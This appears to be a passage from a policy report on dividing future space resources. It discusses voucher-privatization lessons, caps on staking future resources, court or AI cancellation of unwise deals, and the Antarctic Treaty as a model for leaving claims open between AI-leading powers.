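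Tenants of state flats, by contrast, could take ownership for free but didn't have to decide immediately, and Novokmet and colleagues report that some waited until the 2000s. They could also keep living in their flats while they waited. Vouchers expired in mid-1994, so people had to decide what to do with an unfamiliar asset during extreme inflation.

Governments that hand out claims to space resources could avoid this mistake by setting no deadline for using or selling the claims. Removing deadlines wouldn't help with insurance or moral bets, which people have to make before they know the answer. The warning also applies less to great powers, which can afford expert advice and don't need to sell their claims to buy food.

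### Limits on what people can sign away

Forethought suggests capping the share of their own future resources that anyone can stake, perhaps at 10%. Nobody could then lose more than that through a bad deal, but some good deals would shrink. Under a 10% cap, Ava could sell only 5 of her 50 units, and her gain in a large market would fall from 9.2 times to 1.8 times.

Two powers with logarithmic utility would lose much less under such a cap. Suppose they divided only 10% of future resources equally and left the rest to whoever won the race. The loser would get 500 units and the winner 9,500. At even odds, each power would value this deal as much as a guaranteed 2,180 units or so, compared with 100 if they made no deal. A cap is therefore easier to justify for great powers than it might seem, because the first few hundred units provide much of the protection against losing the race.

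Courts could also cancel deals that were clearly unwise when people made them. They now do this only in extreme cases, such as duress, and not for poor judgement alone. Forethought thinks future courts could go further, with AI helping them to distinguish a real mistake from a loser's regret. But nobody will give much for a promise that a court may cancel. In his trade with Ava, Ben expects to give up 5 units on average and receive 5.4. If he thought there was more than about a 7% chance that a court would excuse her from her side of the deal, he would refuse or ask for more.

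Testing whether people understand a deal before they agree to it would prevent some mistakes. But people already disagree about how much someone must understand before agreeing to euthanasia or organ donation, and claims on other stars would be much harder to explain. A strict test might also exclude poorer people from insurance they need, while wealthy people could hire tutors to help them pass. The parties could instead agree that a future AI model may cancel their deal if it finds the terms badly conceived. Careless people are the least likely to include such a clause, so Forethought suggests that governments could require it for some deals.

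### Leaving the question open in Antarctica

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 was an early agreement that left the division of Antarctica open. Seven countries had claimed parts of the continent, and some claims overlapped. The historian Peter Beck cites a former British official who thought that "fear of chaos" over these claims was a principal reason for the treaty. According to the text in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The Antarctic Treaty*, no country may make a new claim while the treaty is in force, and nothing a country does there meanwhile can strengthen an old one. This removes much of the reason for countries to hurry to establish a presence there.

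Since June 1991, any party with a vote has been able to call a conference to review the Antarctic Treaty. A later protocol banned mining. Changing the ban requires unanimity until 2048, when any voting party may request a review. The ban doesn't expire then, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection*. ASOC's *The Antarctic Treaty* explains that three quarters of the voting parties would then have to adopt any change, and that the ban can't end unless binding rules on mining replace it. However, Daily Maverick (2025) reports that American negotiators insisted on a withdrawal clause that applies from 2048.

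The Antarctic arrangement keeps the old rules in force if the parties can't agree on new ones, so a country gains less by stalling than it would if the agreement expired. Two AI powers could similarly guarantee each other a minimum share now and ban claims on everything else until both agree on how to divide it.

Such a ban would be harder to maintain than the one in Antarctica, where cold and distance have made mining unattractive and no country could use the minerals to overpower the rest. A power with a decisive lead in AI could leave the agreement and take whatever it wanted. The powers could leave most of the division open for decades, but they would therefore have to agree to do so while neither had such a lead.
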